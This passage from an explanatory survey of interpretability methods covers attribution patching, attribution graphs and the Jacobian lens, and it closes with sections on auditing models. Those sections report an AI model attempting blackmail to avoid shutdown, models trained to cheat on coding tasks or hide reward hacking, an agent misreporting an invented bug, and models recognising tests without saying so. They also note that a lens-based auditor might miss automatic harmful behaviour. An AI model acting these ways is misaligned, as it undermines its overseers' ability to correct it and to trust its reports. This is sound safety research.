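The large errors on facts are puzzling. Averaging the gradient over enough points along the path should give the exact effect of a patch, for the same reason that integrated gradients scores add up to the full change in output. Yet two methods still leave an error of about 64 percent for Pythia. On Pythia's names task, averaging about 40 gradients gave an error of 18.8 percent, no better than averaging ten. So curvature probably doesn't explain most of the remaining error. The measured patches may differ in some detail from the ones whose effects the gradients are used to estimate.

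Attribution patching can still rank components usefully when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. Its rank correlation with real patching was 0.72 for Gemma on facts, despite the 51.7 percent error, but as low as 0.35 for Pythia-410M. On the names task in GPT-2, it found 19 of the 20 most important heads. It ranked the missing head 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th, because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. This head detects repeated names, so any explanation that left it out would have missed an important step. The curvature correction moved the head up to 12th.

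Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a bigger difference for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. They present this case as an example of the improvement, so it probably isn't typical. A few badly estimated components can also greatly lower this kind of correlation, and the first MLP was already a problem in GPT-2 Small.

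Other tests evaluate a whole circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the gradient to estimate the importance of every connection and removed the least important ones. This worked better than earlier automated methods that relied on real patches. On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, attribution methods were also among the best at locating circuits, along with methods that learn which parts to switch off.

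MIB's results don't measure the accuracy of individual estimates, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains that one of MIB's scores measures how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task. A method can score well on this and still give poor estimates for single components. Zhang and Wang tested one method designed for whole circuits, and its estimates for single components were worse than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

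### Attribution graphs

A list of important heads or neurons is still hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, instead traces the effects of more interpretable features. The researchers train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

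For a given prompt, they build an attribution graph as follows:

1. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's version, plus an error term that makes up the difference.
2. Hold the attention weights, and the numbers that normalisation divides by, at their values for this prompt.
3. Do a backward pass from one feature towards the earlier ones, without going through other MLP outputs on the way.
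4. Multiply each derivative by the activation of the earlier feature.

Step 2 makes the effect of one feature on another linear. For example, a head with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 turns the values 2 and 10 into 0.7·2 + 0.3·10 = 4.4. If the weights can't change, raising the first value by 1 always raises the result by 0.7. The direct effect of an earlier feature is then

activation of the earlier feature × derivative of the later feature's input.

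If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the derivative is 0.5, its direct effect on the later feature is 1.5. If the other direct effects are 2 and −0.5, the later feature's total input is 3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. People then group similar features by hand.

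One of the published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". In the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, some more precisely than others. Features late in the model combine these paths to produce 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. If the graph is right, disrupting the features for the last digit of either number should disrupt the last digit of the answer but have little effect on its size. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the features for the approximate sum stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features likewise didn't affect the last-digit path. These results support the separation into paths, but the graph is less useful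 for predicting the exact wrong answer. The final 8 in 98 is what the model would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same pattern, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and give a final 2, but it answered 91.

These interventions are weaker evidence than they may seem. They held the attention weights fixed, as the graph does, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so the model may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar internal state. In another example, where the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an initial N, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer. That could make the effects look stronger than they usually are.

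Across prompts, the interventions are reported to be generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. The transcoder reproduces only part of what the model does. Without the error terms, the replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 percent, which excludes many easy cases. Adding the error terms raises the match to 100 percent, but they have no incoming connections, so their contribution remains unexplained.

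The graphs also leave out why a head attends to one position rather than another. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences attention, which the method can't show.

It is also unclear how much the special features help. MIB found that features from sparse autoencoders, a related technique, were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses. Transcoders may do better, but Ameisen and colleagues accept that the same steps can produce useful insights when applied to neurons.

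A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Unlike a single graph, a comparison of graphs across prompts gives some evidence that a mechanism is general.

### One linear map for one prompt

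Holding nonlinear parts fixed can turn the whole model into a single linear map. Many of a language model's operations multiply their input by a number that depends on the input. The activation function SiLU, for instance, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 2 the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we fix every such multiplier, along with the attention weights and the normalisation, at their values for a given prompt, the model becomes a weighted sum of the prompt's token vectors, plus any constants in the model. This sum equals the model's original output for that prompt, apart from rounding. A backward pass that treats the fixed numbers as constants gives the weights.

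The map is valid for only one prompt because another prompt would produce different multipliers and attention weights. In the small network, fixing the ReLUs in their states for the input (3, 1) gives x1 + 3·x2, which returns 6 for that input, matching the network's output. For (1, 2), the same formula returns 7, but the network outputs 6.

With smooth functions such as SiLU, the map can be wrong even for tiny changes because it holds the multiplier fixed. If z rises from 2 to 2.1, SiLU's output rises by 0.109, but the fixed multiplier predicts 0.088. The ordinary gradient is almost exactly right here because it includes the change in the multiplier.

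An exact match is also easy to achieve. The formula 2·x1 also returns 6 at (3, 1), as do infinitely many others. The fixed map is more informative than these because its numbers come from the model's own weights and activations. But the match alone doesn't show that changing any one term in the sum would have the predicted effect.

### Testing what the gradients suggest

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to decide which activations to patch first. The program ranks all the activations by their estimated effects, then patches the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This step rules out unimportant activations that got high estimates, so overestimates only waste some computation. Underestimates are a bigger problem, because important activations with low estimates may never be tested.

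One way to check for missed effects is to patch random subsets of the remaining activations and compare the effects of subsets that contain a given activation with the effects of those that don't. This gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be. The calculation assumes that the effects of different activations roughly add up, so strong interactions could make the limit wrong.

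The proposed circuit also needs testing as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends switching off the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, switching off everything else to see whether it survives, and repeating both tests on random sets of components of the same size. According to the survey, circuits typically account for only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

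The gradient is used to propose candidates, since nobody could patch billions of activations one by one. The intervention then tests whether a candidate matters. When the two disagree, as they did about the head that detects repeated names, the gradient estimate is the one to correct.

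## Averaged derivatives as a reading of hidden states: the Jacobian lens

Attribution patching computes each gradient on a single prompt, and the same change to an activation might have a different effect in another prompt. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, instead averages derivatives over many texts. These averages can turn a hidden state into a list of the words it usually makes the model more likely to output.

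### The logit lens

A language model's last step turns its final hidden state into a probability for every token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a hidden state from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm is the model's normalisation, W contains the weights for every token, and softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities.

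The logit lens works fairly well in the later layers because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a late hidden state is already similar to the last one. In earlier layers the list often consists of meaningless fragments, because the model doesn't yet store information in the form that W requires.

### Adding the average Jacobian

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference in form. They use backward passes to find how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t would change the final hidden state at position t′. Their lens uses the average of these Jacobians:

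J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ left every hidden state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, the weights are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "table", and the later layers swap the two numbers. If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens scores a middle hidden state of (1, 3) as 1 for "spider" and 3 for "table". The Jacobian lens turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) before scoring it, so it correctly ranks "spider" above "table".

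The averages come from 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every number in the final hidden state. If that state has 4,096 numbers, the 1,000 prompts need about four million passes, although a program can run many of them together. Once the averages are computed, reading a hidden state takes only one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens averaged over only ten prompts did better than the logit lens.

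The lens averages over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose raising an activation increases the score for "spider" by 2 in each of ten prompts. In only one of them, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also increases the score for "8" by 6. The gradient from that prompt alone ranks "8" first, but the averages over all ten are 2 for "spider" and 0.6 for "8", so the lens associates the activation with "spider". Because the lens includes later positions, it also counts words the model might say further on.

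An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from the early middle layers onwards. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew which unstated word the model needed to reach its answer. The Jacobian lens found that word most reliably on all six, though it was only slightly better than the logit lens on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which it is not meant to do.

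### Swapping one concept for another

A plausible list of words doesn't show that the model uses them, so Gurnee and colleagues changed hidden states and measured the effect on the answer. Each token's lens vector is its row in W · J_ℓ. To swap two concepts, the program calculates how much of each lens vector the hidden state contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7).

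When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

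The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

A separate question is whether lens vectors matter more than other directions that carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts about it. They then divided this vector into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but it had most of the effect:

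| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap counted as a success if the new item became one of the five most likely answers. In the second column, the new answer had to rank first. The last row shows that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to restore the concept in the form the lens measures.

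Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers differently or represents them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

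### Removing the strongest directions

There are more lens vectors than numbers in a hidden state, so together they could reproduce any hidden state exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as all the vectors that can be made by adding a few lens vectors in non-negative amounts. Typically, about 25 lens vectors contributed more than random directions would. These explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

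To test what this small part does, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, because removing those would damage the answer directly. When they removed vectors over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps.

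The control for this experiment, removing ten random directions, is weak. The lens vectors were chosen because they were strongly active, so removing them changes a hidden state more. Any damage might also hurt performance more on difficult tasks. In a separate test, where models described their own experience, removing lens vectors made the language much more mechanical, but disturbances of equal size had little effect. Using disturbances of equal size as a control on all the tasks would make the evidence stronger.

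Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results using global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible in the brain when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They argue that the J-space has a similar function, but don't claim that language models reproduce the brain's architecture and take no position on subjective experience. The swap and removal results don't depend on this interpretation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to invited commentary from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability.

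### Looking for unstated intentions

An auditor might use the lens to find concepts that don't appear in a model's output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

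Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". In its written reasoning, the model called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 without the change. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. These figures compare the altered model only with an intact one, so they don't rule out that removing the vectors for unrelated words would also have led to some blackmail.

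They also applied the lens to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, its readouts at the start of an answer often contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. Another had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. Its readouts contained "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while a comparison model's never did. Neither word appeared when they used the logit lens instead.

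These are good controlled tests, but the researchers knew what the models had learned, so they knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to pick out the important words from long lists. In the coding model, the suspicious words were already common after it had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practiced cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

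A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues took "fake" to mean that the model thought the situation was staged. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, they took the word to mean that the model distrusted the results. In the coding model, they took it as a sign of deceptive intent. Each interpretation is reasonable in context, but most of the meaning comes from that context.

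A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug, the model had to write a progress report, which a grader scored for dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the retrained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removal reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

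### What averaging keeps and loses

An average Jacobian can behave differently from every Jacobian that was averaged. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve a vector's length, but their average sends every vector to zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a visible difference of this kind in four open language models, where the average Jacobian stretched its main directions by different amounts than the individual Jacobians stretched theirs.

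They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. For any direction in the hidden state, the size of its effect in the average Jacobian is

a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where

- a is the average size of its effect on the final hidden states, over all contexts and later positions;
- ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next, from 0 to 1;
- ρ_c measures how consistent the effect is between contexts, also from 0 to 1.

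Suppose a direction's effect is a single number, equal to 4 and 2 at two later positions in one context and to −3 and 1 in another. The average size, ignoring signs, is 2.5. The effect averages 3 in the first context and −1 in the second. The average size of these two averages is 2, so ρ_τ is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so ρ_c is 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying 2.5, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 1, the effect that remains in the lens.

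Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers that learned to predict artificial sequences. Each sequence depended on three hidden variables, and the researchers controlled how long each variable's influence lasted, how it changed between positions and whether its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order almost every time. The researchers tested only toy models, but the formula is an identity that holds for any average of Jacobians.

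The theory accounts for some of the earlier findings without assuming a global workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens listed "orange". Ostrow and colleagues point out that such an instruction should have a steady effect at every position, and the averaging preserves steady effects. They also prove that a direction the lens selects can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so the J-space's small share of the variance isn't evidence that it is special. They take no position on whether the J-space is a global workspace.

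This also makes the swap results less surprising. Interventions should work well on directions with large, consistent effects, and the remainder of a concept vector excludes many of these directions by construction. But the theory doesn't predict that changing "spider" to "ant" will make the model give the correct number of legs for an ant, so that result still provides evidence about how the model reaches its answer.

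Averaging can also hide large effects. If a direction raises a word's score by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens emphasising effects that change quickly from one position to the next, which might help with grammar, for instance. In their toy models, these variants picked out the faster-changing variables, but effects that reverse between contexts would still cancel out.

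### A test on unspoken recognition

Measuring how well the lens detects that a model has recognised a test requires knowing when the model has recognised one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label this itself. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on fictional documents about AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training then discouraged the model from mentioning evaluations in its reasoning.

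How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the model had been told about its situation. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 percent of answers normally and in 94 percent when the model was told in its instructions that this was an evaluation. Telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1 percent on every dataset in that comparison.

Donnelly and colleagues built the lens from the original Qwen model, applied it to the trained model's hidden states and added up the probabilities of words related to evaluation. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the results from just before the model began reasoning, for Anthropic's readout and for an extended word list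 that also subtracts words about ordinary use.

| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's readout was close to guessing. The extended list was clearly better, but its 0.717 is probably an overestimate because it was the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions. The BBH result is also doubtful, since whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" is enough to predict the sign there with an AUC of 0.973. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and the best activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, had 0.632. The lens did at least as well as the other methods, but no method was reliable.

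The label has weaknesses too. The sign was more common on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but slightly less common on those where it had suspected an evaluator's intentions. The lens might be better at detecting that suspicion. The two studies also tested different things. Removing "fictional" and similar words can change what a model does in one scenario even if those words sort thousands of prompts poorly into recognised and unrecognised tests.

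### Limits and use on other models

The lens can list only single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readouts as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging hidden states from passages that stop just before a given word. The resulting vectors worked for longer words but, like the tuned lens, sometimes gave the final answer too early.

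In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because the model doesn't yet represent anything that can be expressed in words, or because the average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. Some readouts in later layers make no sense either. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

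Nearly all the evidence for the lens comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic released the code and worked with Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, to set up a public demonstration on open models. Ostrow and colleagues and Donnelly and colleagues have shown that others can compute the lens for open models, but they studied its mathematics and its use as a detector. It would be more valuable for outside researchers to repeat the swapping and removal experiments, which are the strongest evidence for the method.

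### When a listed word makes no difference

An ordinary gradient describes how one chosen output would respond in one prompt. The Jacobian lens needs no chosen output, and its vectors can have a predictable effect across many prompts, as the France and China swap did. It is therefore better for forming hypotheses about what a hidden state represents, but a word may appear in the readout without affecting what the model is doing.

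Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight passages in different languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained in fluent Spanish.

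The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the width instead, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had evidently kept track of the width in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way, and an auditor reading the lens would then see no sign of it.
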